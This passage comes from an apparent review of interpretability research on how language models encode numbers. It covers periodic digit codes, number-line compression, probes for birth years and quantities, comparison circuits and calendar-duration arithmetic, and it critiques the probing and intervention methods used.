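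They also showed that relying on a general-purpose tool can lead someone to underestimate how much of a long number a model keeps in one place. Numbers above 999 take several tokens in these models. TunedLens, which translates activations into predictions of words, recovered the earlier parts of a long number from its last token at most half the time. The sine probe recovered the part immediately before the last token with 99% accuracy.

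With single neurons, too, the results depend on the search method. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for neurons that respond to magnitude in 17 models. Ranking neurons by linear correlation with the number revealed only neurons whose activity rises or falls steadily as the number increases. Fitting a curve with a bend also revealed neurons in every model that are most active around one particular number.

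Wu and colleagues then checked whether these peaked neurons respond similarly to "17" and "seventeen", as they should if they encode value. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, responses to the two forms correlated at 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. Levy and Geva also report that their digit probes work on numbers written as words, even though the probes weren't trained on them. These results favour the value account over the idea that the models encode only spelling. They are weaker evidence against the co-occurrence account, because "17" and "seventeen" probably occur near many of the same words.

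### Fourier spikes without readable remainders

Researchers often detect periodic codes with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each period. For the vectors e(n) of the numbers 0 to N − 1, the strength at frequency ν is the squared length of

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

and a spike at ν = 1/T means that the vectors have a pattern of period T.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including transformer language models from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 and the static embeddings GloVe and FastText. The same spikes appear without any model, in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that round numbers are heavily overrepresented in such text, which is enough to make frequency rise and fall every ten numbers.

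A spike might therefore reflect nothing more than frequency. To find out, Fu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read n mod T from a number's vector. They scored it by Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification:

κ = 100 × (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

They trained several networks of comparable size on the same 10 billion tokens of text. All had the spikes, but their remainders were not equally readable:

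| System | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 78 |
| word2vec | 29 |
| Table of PMI values, negatives set to 0 | 27 |
| LSTM | near 0 |
| Frequency of each number | near 0 |

Gated DeltaNet is a linear recurrent network, a recent design that reads text in order and updates a memory with simple linear steps. The LSTM is an older recurrent network with more complicated updates. The LSTM's spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

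Fu and colleagues proved that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for a linear classifier to read the remainder. It is necessary because the total strength at period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on) is proportional to how far apart the average vectors of the remainder classes are. If that strength is zero, all classes have the same average and, as in the theorem from *LEACE*, a linear classifier can't use the vectors to predict the remainder.

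To show that it is not sufficient, they give each number a single entry:

e(n) = A × (n mod T) + B × ⌊n/T⌋

where ⌊n/T⌋ is the number of whole times T goes into n. For odd and even numbers, T is 2. With A = 10, the numbers from 0 to 9 get these entries for a small and a large B:

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 13 | 4 | 14 |
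| B = 11 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 21 | 22 | 32 | 33 | 43 | 44 | 54 |

In both rows the odd numbers average 10 more than the even ones, so the strength at period 2 is the same. In the first row, all even numbers are below 5 and all odd ones are at least 10, so a single cut at 7 separates them. In the second row, odd and even numbers alternate throughout. A linear classifier can make only one cut, and the best one gets 6 of the 10 right. With 1,000 numbers, the best cut would get 501 right, which is barely above chance.

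The spike measures the distance between the class averages but not the spread within each class. In a real embedding with many entries, a classifier can sometimes cancel that spread. If a second entry in the example recorded ⌊n/2⌋, subtracting B times that entry would cleanly separate the odd and even numbers. A classifier evidently cannot do this with the LSTM's vectors. Their classes overlapped so much that the best achievable separation was about a hundredth of the transformer's. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, raised the LSTM's κ to 39 for T = 10 and to 85 for T = 2.

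### Where readable remainders come from

Fu and colleagues next altered the transformer's training to find out which parts of the text produce readable remainders. In some versions, they limited how many numbers or tokens the model could use at once. In another, they kept each text but replaced its numbers with a run of numbers from other documents. In the most drastic version, they replaced every number with a random one, keeping each number as frequent as before.

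| Change to the training | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most 8 numbers in view together | 77 |
| At most 2 numbers | 53 |
| Only 1 number | 45 |
| At most 64 tokens in view together | 72 |
| At most 8 tokens | 52 |
| At most 2 tokens | 41 |
| Runs of numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Random numbers of the same frequency | near 0 |

The spikes were nearly the same in every version, so frequency alone is enough to produce them. Readable remainders require co-occurrence, and more than one kind contributes. When the context contains only one number, the model can learn only from the surrounding words, and κ is still 45. Letting numbers appear together adds most of the remaining κ. When the numbers come from other documents, they keep their usual sequence but lose their connection with the text, and κ drops to 29.

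This shows that the feature comes from co-occurrence, at least in models of this size trained on ordinary text. It does not mean that the feature encodes only which words a number usually appears with. The model groups 7 and 997 by their shared last digit, even though the two numbers probably appear near very different words.

The largest models encode more than a number's last digit. In the small transformers, remainders for 3, 7 and 9 were close to unreadable. In Llama 3 8B, κ was nearly 100 for T = 3 but at chance for T = 7. In DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, κ was 84 for T = 7 and 92 for T = 9. The result for 7 cannot be a by-product of a code for the last digit, because no single digit of a number determines its remainder when divided by 7.

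Training on arithmetic alone can produce readable remainders. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition with numbers of up to nine digits, split into tokens of three digits each. To add 617 and 588, such a model writes 205 in the last token and carries 1, so it must compute each token's sum mod 1,000. These models had near-perfect scores for T = 2, 5 and 10. Models trained only on sums below 1,000, where every number is one token and nothing carries over, scored near chance.

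The number base also matters. Remainders for 3, 5 and 15 were readable after training on addition in base 15, but none were in base 16. Fu and colleagues attribute this to 10 and 15 each being the product of two different primes, which lets a model split the problem into two smaller ones, whereas 16 is a power of 2. This explanation is plausible but not established, since only three bases were tested.

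### Number frequency and the compressed line

Frequency may also explain why the number line is compressed. According to an argument from neuroscience, a system with limited precision does best to devote most of that precision to the most frequent values. In the simplest version, a number's position on the line is the share of all occurrences that belong to smaller numbers. If each number n occurs in proportion to 1/n, its position grows as log n.

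Cacioli counted six million whole numbers in web text and found that their frequency falls roughly as 1/n^0.77. Under the simple version, position then grows as n^0.23, and AlQuabeh and colleagues' β should be 10^0.23, or about 1.7. All six of their measured values were lower than this along the direction of greatest variation, which would mean the models compress large numbers more than predicted. But five of the six were higher along the direction that best predicts the numbers, so the comparison does not settle how closely the models follow frequency. Wu and colleagues derive a similar optimum and find that models follow it only in part, since the models have neurons that peak at one number, which the optimum does not require.

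Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, counted the integers up to 10,000 in four collections of training text, fitted the rate at which frequency falls with size, and measured β in nine models trained on those collections. The number line is less compressed in models trained on text where frequency falls less steeply, so that large numbers are relatively more common. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational. Four collections give only four rates of decline, and texts with more large numbers may differ in other ways, such as containing more tables or scientific writing.

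*Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) reports another correlation, of 0.83 to 0.85, between how often a number occurs and how much its activation varies across sentences. But smaller numbers also occur more often, so the correlation could be due to size rather than frequency.

*FoNE*, by Zhou, Fu and colleagues, goes furthest, claiming that the vectors of number tokens mainly reflect frequency rather than numerical properties, and proposes replacing them with fixed sines and cosines. The sine probe's near-perfect readings count against a strong form of that claim, because frequency alone could hardly identify each of 1,000 numbers. Frequency remains a plausible cause of the line's compression. Training the same model on texts that differ only in how often large numbers occur would test this directly.

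## Comparing two numbers or two quantities

Comparisons can show whether a model uses the values that probes read from its activations. A model can often pick the larger of two numbers from their rough magnitudes. It may not need magnitudes at all to pick which of two people was born first, if the words around their names already suggest the answer.

### Who was born first?

Heinzerling and Inui studied how models recall single facts, not how they compare them, but later experiments on comparison use their method. Partial least squares (PLS) regression looks for directions along which activations vary together with a chosen target, here the year a model gives when asked for someone's year of birth. Principal components, by contrast, ignore the target. Let each row of X be one person's activation and let y list the years, both with their means subtracted. The first PLS direction is

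v = Xᵀy / ‖Xᵀy‖

This is a weighted sum of the activations, with positive weights for people born later than average and negative weights for people born earlier. Repeating the procedure on what remains gives more directions. In Llama-2-13B, seven directions were enough to predict birth years with an R² of 0.91.

They then added multiples of a direction to the activations of 100 new names and asked the model for the property. For birth years, the multiple and the stated year had an average rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means that every larger multiple led to a later year. For longitude, it was only 0.55, and the largest multiples moved some stated longitudes by thousands of degrees, although longitude runs only from −180 to 180.

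The directions were also far from specific to one property. In Llama-2-7B, the population the model stated for a place correlated at 0.70 with how far an activation was moved along the birth-year direction, but only at 0.65 for the population direction. Across nine properties, the correlation averaged 0.65 for a direction's intended property and 0.53 for the others. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that this model may have a shared subspace for "small" to "large", which the context then maps to a particular quantity.

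*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such directions also affect comparisons, such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?". The researchers used only people and places whose dates or latitudes Llama 3 8B could state correctly. With the best of ten wordings, the model got 76% of birth-year comparisons right, 75% of death-year comparisons and 56% of latitude comparisons, where guessing gives about 50%. With several other wordings it did little better than guessing. Evidently, a model can state two values correctly and still not compare them reliably.

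From the activations in correctly answered comparisons, five PLS directions predicted each property with an R² above 0.8. El-Shangiti and colleagues then changed the activation h at the last token of the second name:

h ← h + α v/‖v‖

Here v is the first PLS direction and α sets the strength of the push. For birth and death years, pushing along v changed many more answers than pushing in a random direction. For latitude, where the model was nearly guessing, the difference was small. The paper concludes that the model extracts a number for each name and then uses these numbers to answer.

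The measure of success counts every changed answer, so it is too loose to support that conclusion. If the model compares years, moving Messi's birth to a later year can only change answers from "no" to "yes". A direction that favoured the answer "no" would change as many answers as one that encoded the year. Random directions control for general disruption, but not for a direction that favours one answer. Even changes from "no" to "yes" could come from a push away from "ancient" and towards "industrial".

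### One magnitude for several properties

The side effects that Heinzerling and Inui found make it unclear whether these directions encode a birth year or only a general magnitude. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, using four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted PLS directions to one property, such as area, and applied them to activations from questions about another, such as population.

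Larger places tend to have more people, so some overlap is natural. In the knowledge base Wikidata, area and population have a rank correlation of 0.57. Errors in reading values from activations normally weaken correlations, yet some correlations in the models were as strong as those in the data or stronger. Such properties therefore appear to be more closely related in the models than in the data.

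The directions for when a person started working predicted birth years better than the directions fitted to birth years did. To find out which property a direction mainly follows, Takagi and colleagues used partial correlation, which measures how closely a and b go together once c is held fixed:

r(a, b | c) = [r(a, b) − r(a, c) r(b, c)] / √[(1 − r(a, c)²)(1 − r(b, c)²)]

In an invented example, a probe is fitted to predict the year a person's career began. Its output correlates at 0.88 with that year and at 0.90 with birth year, and the two years correlate at 0.98 with each other. With career year held fixed, the output still correlates at 0.40 with birth year, but with birth year held fixed, its correlation with career year is −0.02. The probe therefore follows birth year, despite its high raw correlation with career year.

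Llama 3.1 8B showed a milder version of this. Its career directions had a partial correlation above 0.4 with birth year and below 0.2 with the career year, while its birth-year directions mainly followed birth year. Similarly, directions for population mostly tracked population, but those for area also tracked population to a considerable degree. Takagi and colleagues suggest that models store the more popular fact more strongly and mix the less popular one with it. The exact figures for birth and career years deserve caution because the test included only 402 people and, when two properties correlate at 0.98, a difference of 0.02 in the raw correlations produces a large difference in the partial ones.

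Numbers elsewhere in the prompt also affected the stored magnitude. Takagi and colleagues put up to eight questions and answers about other places before questions such as "What is the area of Sapporo?" With the true answer held fixed, the models gave larger numbers when the example answers were larger. The effect grew with the number of examples and was stronger in smaller models. The PLS reading at the final question mark shifted in the same way. In larger models, the shifted reading had less influence on the answer, so those models must have used something besides the magnitude on these directions.

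Some of this influence may be reasonable, since example areas can indicate whether to answer in square kilometres or square miles, but birth years involve no choice of unit. Given these results, the pushes in the comparison experiment probably moved, at least in part, a magnitude shared by several properties. Such a magnitude is not the year of birth itself, but it does not depend on one set of words, so it fits the value account better than a feature for the vocabulary of a period would.

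### The larger of two numerals

When a model compares bare numerals, it does not have to recall anything, so researchers can follow the comparison more closely. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) traced the comparison through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers and splits numbers into single digits. They gave the model one worked example followed by an unfinished sentence, such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The model completed the sentence correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

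Their interchange interventions can separate a number's size from its identity. Suppose the model is comparing 12 and 61 to find the larger number. The researchers replace part of the activation at "12" with the same part from a run in which the first number was 99. The model should answer 99 if that part carries the number's identity. It instead answered 12, as it should if the part carries only the size, because it would then treat the first number as the larger one and copy what is written there.

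The comparison goes through these steps:

1. By layer 13, the activation at each number contains a direction along which its position rises with the number.
2. In layer 14, a single attention head, one of the units that bring in information from other tokens, copies the first number's position to the place of the second number. It does so whatever the first number is.
3. The copied position is added to the second number's activation along a nearly perpendicular direction. The two numbers now have separate coordinates on one plane.
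4. Neurons in layer 14 respond to particular regions of the plane. Some of them compare the two numbers, but only within a limited range.
5. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results and respond according to which number is larger over the whole range.
6. A single direction after layer 15 carries the result.

In symbols, the relevant part of the activation in step 3 is

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

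where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are the two directions, and each f turns a number into a position. A straight line across this plane separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is.

The next table gives the share of swaps after which the model produced exactly the predicted number. The second column covers swaps that changed the apparent size of the first number, and the third column covers swaps that changed the apparent size of the second.

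| Part replaced | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| One direction at the first number, layer 13 | 0.94 | – |
| Whole activation at the first number, layer 13 | 0.00 | – |
| One direction at the second number, layer 13 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| The plane at the second number, layer 14 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Whole activation at the second number, layer 14 | 0.83 | 0.12 |

The first two rows are a reason for caution. Replacing the whole activation also replaces the one direction, yet it almost never had the predicted effect. Either the rest of the activation counteracts the direction, or the direction, which DAS found by training, affects the model in a way that ordinary activations do not.

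The evidence from the plane is more convincing. For the first number, replacing only the part of the activation in the plane works almost as well as replacing the whole activation. For the second number it works much better, because the whole activation also carries the last digit. For example, when the researchers replaced the activation at 33 with one from 70, the model answered 30. If only the first digit counts, replacing the whole activation succeeds in 99% of cases and replacing the part in the plane succeeds in 95%. The direction for the second number is the one along which activations vary most, so the researchers could find it without training on the model's answers.

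Twelve of the 37,888 neurons in layers 14 and 15, six in each layer, account for much of the comparison. Swapping the plane had a much weaker effect when these neurons were held at their previous values.

The activations at each number form a curve, as expected from the periodic and other codes for single numerals. For this task, however, the model can rely on one straight direction through the curve. The same was true for three numbers. At each new number, the model computed whether it was the largest so far, and a later attention head used these results to find the answer.

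This is close to calculation as defined at the start. The model places each number on a scale and compares the two positions in the same way whatever the numbers are. But the interventions used only pairs at least 10 apart with different first digits. The first digit alone is enough to order such pairs, so a coarse magnitude, or even just the tens digit, could explain every result in the table. The model also orders 47 and 48 correctly, but the experiments do not show whether it uses the same plane for that. Hindupur and colleagues add that they have shown that the directions are sufficient for changing the answer, but not that they are necessary for producing it.

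Their account may explain why El-Shangiti and colleagues could change answers about birth years only in roughly the first half of the layers. In the same Qwen model, the effect disappeared at around layer 16. If the model compares years as it compares numerals, it has finished the comparison by layer 15, and changing a value after that would no longer affect the answer.

### A probe that fits any labels

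Cacioli also used a linear probe on Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B to look for a direction that encodes magnitude in comparisons. The probe's R² was 1.0 at every layer, but this result is not evidence about either model.

The activations have 4,096 entries, and Cacioli used only 26 numbers. Fitting the probe means finding 4,096 weights that satisfy 26 equations, one for each number. As long as no activation is a weighted sum of the others, an exact solution always exists. One such solution is

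w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

because multiplying it by X gives XXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, which is y. Nothing in this calculation depends on what y contains. If we labelled the activation for 1 as 1,000 and shuffled the other labels too, the probe would fit just as perfectly. (A small ridge penalty changes little.) The score therefore cannot show which layer represents magnitude best, or whether any layer represents it at all. Only a score on numbers left out of the fitting could do that.

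Cacioli recognised the problem and added other checks. The main direction of variation among the 26 activations had to correlate above 0.80 with the logarithm of the number. Pushes along the probe's direction also had to change the model's choices more than pushes along ten random directions. In layer 5 of Llama 3, pushes along the probe's direction changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as random pushes. In layer 23, where the distances between activations follow the logarithms most closely, they had hardly more effect than random pushes.

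Cacioli concludes that the layers with the clearest geometry are not the ones that do the comparing. This fits the timing in Qwen, where the comparison finishes well before the last layers. But the failed push in layer 23 is weak evidence by itself, because countless directions fit 26 numbers perfectly and the probe may have picked the wrong one.

The models' answers are stronger evidence that a model may not be able to use a magnitude that can be read from its activations. Llama 3 was right 99.9% of the time when asked which of two numerals is larger. Mistral scored 50.0% because it favoured one answer position regardless of the numbers, even though the distances between its activations are just as logarithmic as Llama 3's. The version of Llama 3 without instruction training has the same geometry and also scored 50% on a comparison task, because it did not follow the instruction.

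Cacioli's main task compared quantities in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama 3 was correct 75% of the time when one number was 5% larger than the other, and 89% of the time when it was three times as large. We would expect this pattern if the model were comparing imprecise magnitudes. The same model makes almost no errors when it compares numerals, so it must have access to more exact information for those comparisons.

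Llama 3 and Mistral were at chance when comparing durations or distances in different units, such as "5 minutes" and "2 hours". Cacioli found that activations for equal quantities in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", were less similar than those for different quantities in the same unit, which may explain the models' poor performance.

The value account predicts the reverse for a feature of duration. However, the measure compares whole activations, which may mostly reflect the unit's name and the digits. A small subspace could follow duration in any unit without making the whole activations similar. Cacioli had planned to repeat the task with a single unit if this problem arose, but did not, so the poor results could come from a failure to convert units or a failure to compare durations at all.

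### 110 centimetres or 1.2 metres

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested models on comparisons between units, with questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The numerals ranged from 0.001 to just under 10,000.

A model could answer by converting both quantities to one unit and comparing the results. It could also compare the two numerals, compare the two units, and combine the outcomes. Logarithms to base 10 make it easy to see how these cues relate to the right answer. For numerals r₁ and r₂ with units of size s₁ and s₂, in metres,

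numeral cue = log r₁ − log r₂

unit cue = log s₁ − log s₂

margin = numeral cue + unit cue

The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numeral cue is 2.04 − 0.08 = +1.96. A centimetre is 0.01 metres, so the unit cue is −2 − 0 = −2. The margin is 1.96 − 2 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is larger.

| Comparison | Numeral cue | Unit cue | Margin | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
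| 110 cm or 1.2 m | +1.96 | −2 | −0.04 | 1.2 m |
| 130 cm or 1.2 m | +2.03 | −2 | +0.03 | 130 cm |
| 110 cm or 120 cm | −0.04 | 0 | −0.04 | 120 cm |
| 3 km or 2 m | +0.18 | +3 | +3.18 | 3 km |

A model that converts units should treat the first and third rows alike, because 1.2 m is 120 cm. A model that registers only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger cannot distinguish the first row from the second, because in both rows the first quantity has the larger numeral and the second has the larger unit. It must therefore get one of those rows wrong unless it can use other information.

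Sasaki and colleagues tested seven versions of the open models Qwen3 and Olmo 3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy was high when the margin between the two quantities was large and dropped sharply as the margin approached zero. Comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be harder than those within one system. Accuracy also varied with the wording of the question, and writing "centimeter" instead of "cm" often helped.

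The same drop may explain why Cacioli's models performed at chance when units were mixed. In Cacioli's number comparisons, the larger number was at most three times the smaller, a margin of 0.48. If the durations and distances were as close as the numbers were, all of those comparisons were in the difficult range.

However, a drop near zero does not show which method a model uses. A model that converted both quantities imprecisely would also make most of its errors on close comparisons, as Llama 3 did with "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". To distinguish conversion from combined cues, Sasaki and colleagues looked at which errors the models make.

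### Predicting the model's preference

They measured how strongly a model prefers each answer by the average log-probability it gives to the answer's tokens. The preference is the score for the first quantity minus the score for the second. They then fitted simple formulas, which they call surrogate models, to predict this preference. One used only the true margin. Another used only the signs of the two cues:

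preference ≈ a × sign(numeral cue) + b × sign(unit cue) + c

They fitted the weights to 20,000 comparisons and tested the formulas on 5,000 others. They also scored the formulas on the close comparisons alone, those with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, where the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller. The R² values for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 are:

| Units | True margin, all | True margin, close | Signs of cues, all | Signs of cues, close |
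|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric length | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Imperial length | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Metric mass | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Metric and imperial mass | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Metric and imperial length | 0.78 | −0.06 | 0.70 | −0.06 |

For metric lengths, the two signs predict the preference better than the true margin does overall, and far better in close comparisons. A formula using the two converted lengths does no better than the margin, at 0.69 overall and 0.04 in close comparisons.

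The margin's score of 0.02 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers fitted each formula to comparisons of all sizes. A straight line fitted to margins spanning several powers of ten predicts almost no preference for a margin of 0.1. It would therefore score poorly on close comparisons even for a model that always chose correctly with full confidence.

When two quantities are nearly equal but have different units, the one with the smaller unit must have the larger numeral. The two cues therefore always have opposite signs, whichever quantity is larger, and their signs show only which side has the larger unit. A model that converted correctly would have no reason to prefer that side, but the R² of 0.76 for the signs means that the model's preference depends heavily on which side has the larger unit.

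Pairs with the same unit are an exception, since the sign of the numeral cue gives the right answer for them. If the sample spread units and powers of ten evenly, these pairs would make up about two fifths of the close comparisons. Even if the signs predicted all of them perfectly, R² could not reach 0.76 unless the remaining pairs showed a systematic preference.

The advantage comes from ignoring how large the differences are. A formula that used the exact values of the two cues, instead of their signs, scored only 0.71 overall and 0.06 on close comparisons, as expected, since the exact values add up to the margin. The model's preference mostly follows which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, and depends little on how much larger they are.

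Lengths in mixed systems are an exception. There the signs did worse than the margin overall and had no predictive value for close comparisons. One likely reason is that the sign of the unit cue is the same for the step from a yard to a metre as for the step from a millimetre to a kilometre, even though a yard is 0.91 metres. Cues that also recorded whether the differences passed certain thresholds reached 0.85 overall, but only 0.30 on close comparisons.

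### Changing the cues inside the model

To test whether the model uses these cues, Sasaki and colleagues trained DAS to find one subspace for the numeral cue and one for the unit cue. Each intervention replaces the two cues in a base question with cues from two different source questions. For example, suppose the base question compares 110 cm with 1.2 m. The first source compares 5 m with 2 km, which gives a numeral cue of +0.40, and the second compares 4 m with 9 cm, which gives a unit cue of +2. The new cues add up to +2.40, so the answer should change from 1.2 m to 110 cm.

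The effect was strongest at the last token of the second quantity, where the model has seen both numerals and both units. In the smallest Qwen3 model, 88 to 96% of swaps gave the predicted answer, depending on the layer and the training run, where chance is 50%. The researchers repeated the search for three other sets of quantities:

- the two lengths after conversion to one scale;
- the two numerals and the two units separately;
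- the numeral cue together with the identity of each unit.

All of these did better than chance, but worse than the two cues in every reported layer. The ranking was largely the same in the other models and systems of units.

The interventions support the view that the model compares numeral with numeral and unit with unit before combining the results. They do not show that the method is a heuristic, because the rule used to predict the answers adds the exact cues, which is a correct way to compare quantities and would get 110 cm and 1.2 m right. The evidence that the model uses only rough versions of the cues comes from its errors and from the success of the signs.

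The subspaces were also large, with 512 dimensions for each cue, whereas Hindupur and colleagues needed a single direction for each number. Larger subspaces make it easier for training to find something that works. This is less of a concern because the two cues kept their advantage when the total was reduced to 256 dimensions.

Together, the errors and the interventions favour combined cues over accurate conversion to one scale. They do not rule out inaccurate conversion, since a model that treated a metre as 90 centimetres would also have a systematic preference near the boundary. Sasaki and colleagues say that their methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism.

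The cues do not fit the co-occurrence account neatly either. The model responds to which numeral is larger across thousands of arbitrary numerals with three decimal places, most of which are very unlikely to have appeared next to each other in its training text. It seems to use values for the parts of a quantity but to lack, or at least not rely on, a precise value for the whole. These models do not meet the value account's prediction in the test proposed at the start, that "1.2 metres" and "120 centimetres" have the same effect.

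These results are for models that answer immediately. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model of the same small size that writes out its reasoning first, often converted units correctly. Asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first to 45.97 mm and chose the second. For easy comparisons, it sometimes also wrote that one quantity was obviously much larger. The experiments do not cover models above 32 billion parameters, so much larger ones may convert units internally without writing out the conversion.

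## Calendar arithmetic: what is readable and what is used

There are 99 days from March 15th to June 22nd. To calculate this, a language model has to find both dates in the question and convert them into a duration. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, tested whether models calculate the duration from the dates that a probe can read in their activations. They mainly studied Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers. It answered 42% of their questions correctly.

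Their probe treats the year as a circle. For day d of the year, it predicts the point

(sin(2πd/365), cos(2πd/365))

March 15th, day 74, is 73 degrees round this circle, and June 22nd, day 173, is 171 degrees round. They fitted the probe to 3,650 prompts, ten for each day of the year. On prompts left out of the fitting, its R² was 0.981 in layer 1, where they ran their main tests, and reached 0.996 elsewhere in the model.

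They then removed parts of the layer 1 activations while the model answered questions. Removing the probe's directions lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, and removing four random directions lowered it by 0.04 points on average. Removing a four-dimensional subspace found by training lowered it from 42% to 0%. Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the probe reads the date from directions the model does not compute with. They call their search for the trained subspace DAS, but it differs in an important way from Geiger and colleagues' method.

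### The angle between two subspaces

Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. A floor and a wall meet in a line, so their first principal angle is 0 degrees and their second is 90.

Let the columns of P and M be orthonormal directions that span the two subspaces, each with k dimensions. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values σᵢ of PᵀM, and the average angle is

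θ = (1/k) Σ arccos σᵢ

Fadnavis and colleagues define the readout–mediator angle as the angle between a probe's subspace (the readout) and the subspace whose removal ruins the model's answers (the mediator).

The measured angles between the probe and DAS subspaces were 88.3 degrees for two dimensions and 87.9 for four, about what random subspaces would give. In a space with many dimensions, random subspaces are almost perpendicular. The squared entries of a random unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the squared cosine of the vector's angle to a fixed k-dimensional subspace averages k/d. For four dimensions out of 2,304, this is 1/576, which gives a cosine of about 1/24 and an angle of 87.6 degrees. For two dimensions, the angle is 88.3 degrees.

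Fadnavis and colleagues argue that we should expect this. The weights of a least-squares probe are proportional to Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activation's entries and c is their covariance with the date. The single direction whose removal does the most damage is approximately the top eigenvector of the average of ggᵀ, where g lists how fast the model's output changes with each entry. These two directions need not coincide, because the first depends on how activations vary with the date and the second depends on what the later layers respond to.

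But if a large angle is the default, it says little about any particular probe. The paper's own comparison of methods on Gemma 2 2B illustrates this:

| Four-dimensional subspace removed | Average angle to the DAS subspace | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 88° | 0.04 |
| Probe | 88° | 0.6 |
| INLP | 88° | 0 |
| LEACE | 87° | −1 |
| Directions that most affect the answer's probability | 85° | 5–6 |
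| Top four principal components | 87° | 18.5 |

The LEACE directions and the principal components are equally far in angle from the DAS subspace. Removing the LEACE directions doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but when the principal components are removed, the model loses nearly half of its correct answers. The effect of removing directions is therefore much better evidence of whether the model uses them than their angle to the DAS subspace.

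### From dates to durations

Fadnavis and colleagues also propose how the model turns two dates into a duration. An attention head scores pairs of tokens, and these scores determine where it draws information from. The researchers computed the scores for every pair of days in the year, using the average activation for each day, and then averaged them by the interval between the days. In 24 of Gemma's 208 heads, the scores stood out strongly at particular intervals, which clustered around 30 and 61 days in either direction. Heads in Qwen 2.5 1.5B showed the same two intervals. Neither model had a cluster at seven days.

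Thirty days is about one month, and most pairs of neighbouring months total 61 days. The 99 days from March 15th to June 22nd, for example, can be split into 61 days to May 15th, 30 more to June 14th, and the remaining 8. On this account, the heads combine information from dates one or two months apart, and neurons in later layers convert it into a number of days. The neurons add information mainly along the probe's directions in layers 18 and 19, and mainly along the DAS subspace from layer 20 onwards. The paper interprets this as a change from encoding dates to encoding durations.

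There is moderately good evidence that the heads take part in the calculation. Removing the ten strongest together lowered accuracy by 17.2 points, although removing any one alone had no effect. Nearly all of the drop came from heads in layers 11 and 12. Heads in layers 23 to 25 had the same pattern of intervals but contributed almost nothing to the drop, so the pattern alone does not show that a head takes part in the calculation.

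The evidence for the conversion is weaker. Removing the neurons' output from any one of layers 18 to 24 worsened the model's predictions, which shows that the neurons matter but not what they compute. Interpreting the change as one from "when" to "how long" requires already knowing what the two subspaces mean. The proposal is also somewhat at odds with the main conclusion, because if layers 18 and 19 write the date along the probe's directions for later layers to convert, then the model does use those directions, at least in that part of the network.

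### Other models, other tasks and an untrained network

The collapse under DAS is not peculiar to one model:

| Model and task | Normal accuracy | DAS subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, durations | 44% | 0% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 2B, durations | 42% | 0% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, durations | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B, durations | 51% | 6% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B, steps along a number line | 20% | 0% | 19% |
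| Gemma 2 2B, single-digit addition | 100% | 32% | 100% |

Removing the probe's directions did not lower accuracy on the number line or on addition. However, the addition test used only 25 prompts. As with Cacioli's 26 numbers, the probe's R² of 1.0 on so few items means little unless it was measured on held-out sums.

Fadnavis and colleagues also fitted the date probe to Pythia-1.4B at eight points in its training. R² was already 0.956 before training, when the weights were random, and rose to 0.998 by the end.

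An untrained network has learned neither dates nor which words occur together, so neither the value account nor the co-occurrence account can explain this reading. A likely explanation is that each month's name starts out with its own random vector, which the probe learns to match with a part of the year. The month alone is almost enough. A probe that placed every date in the middle of its month would have an R² of

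(sin 15° / (π/12))² = 0.977

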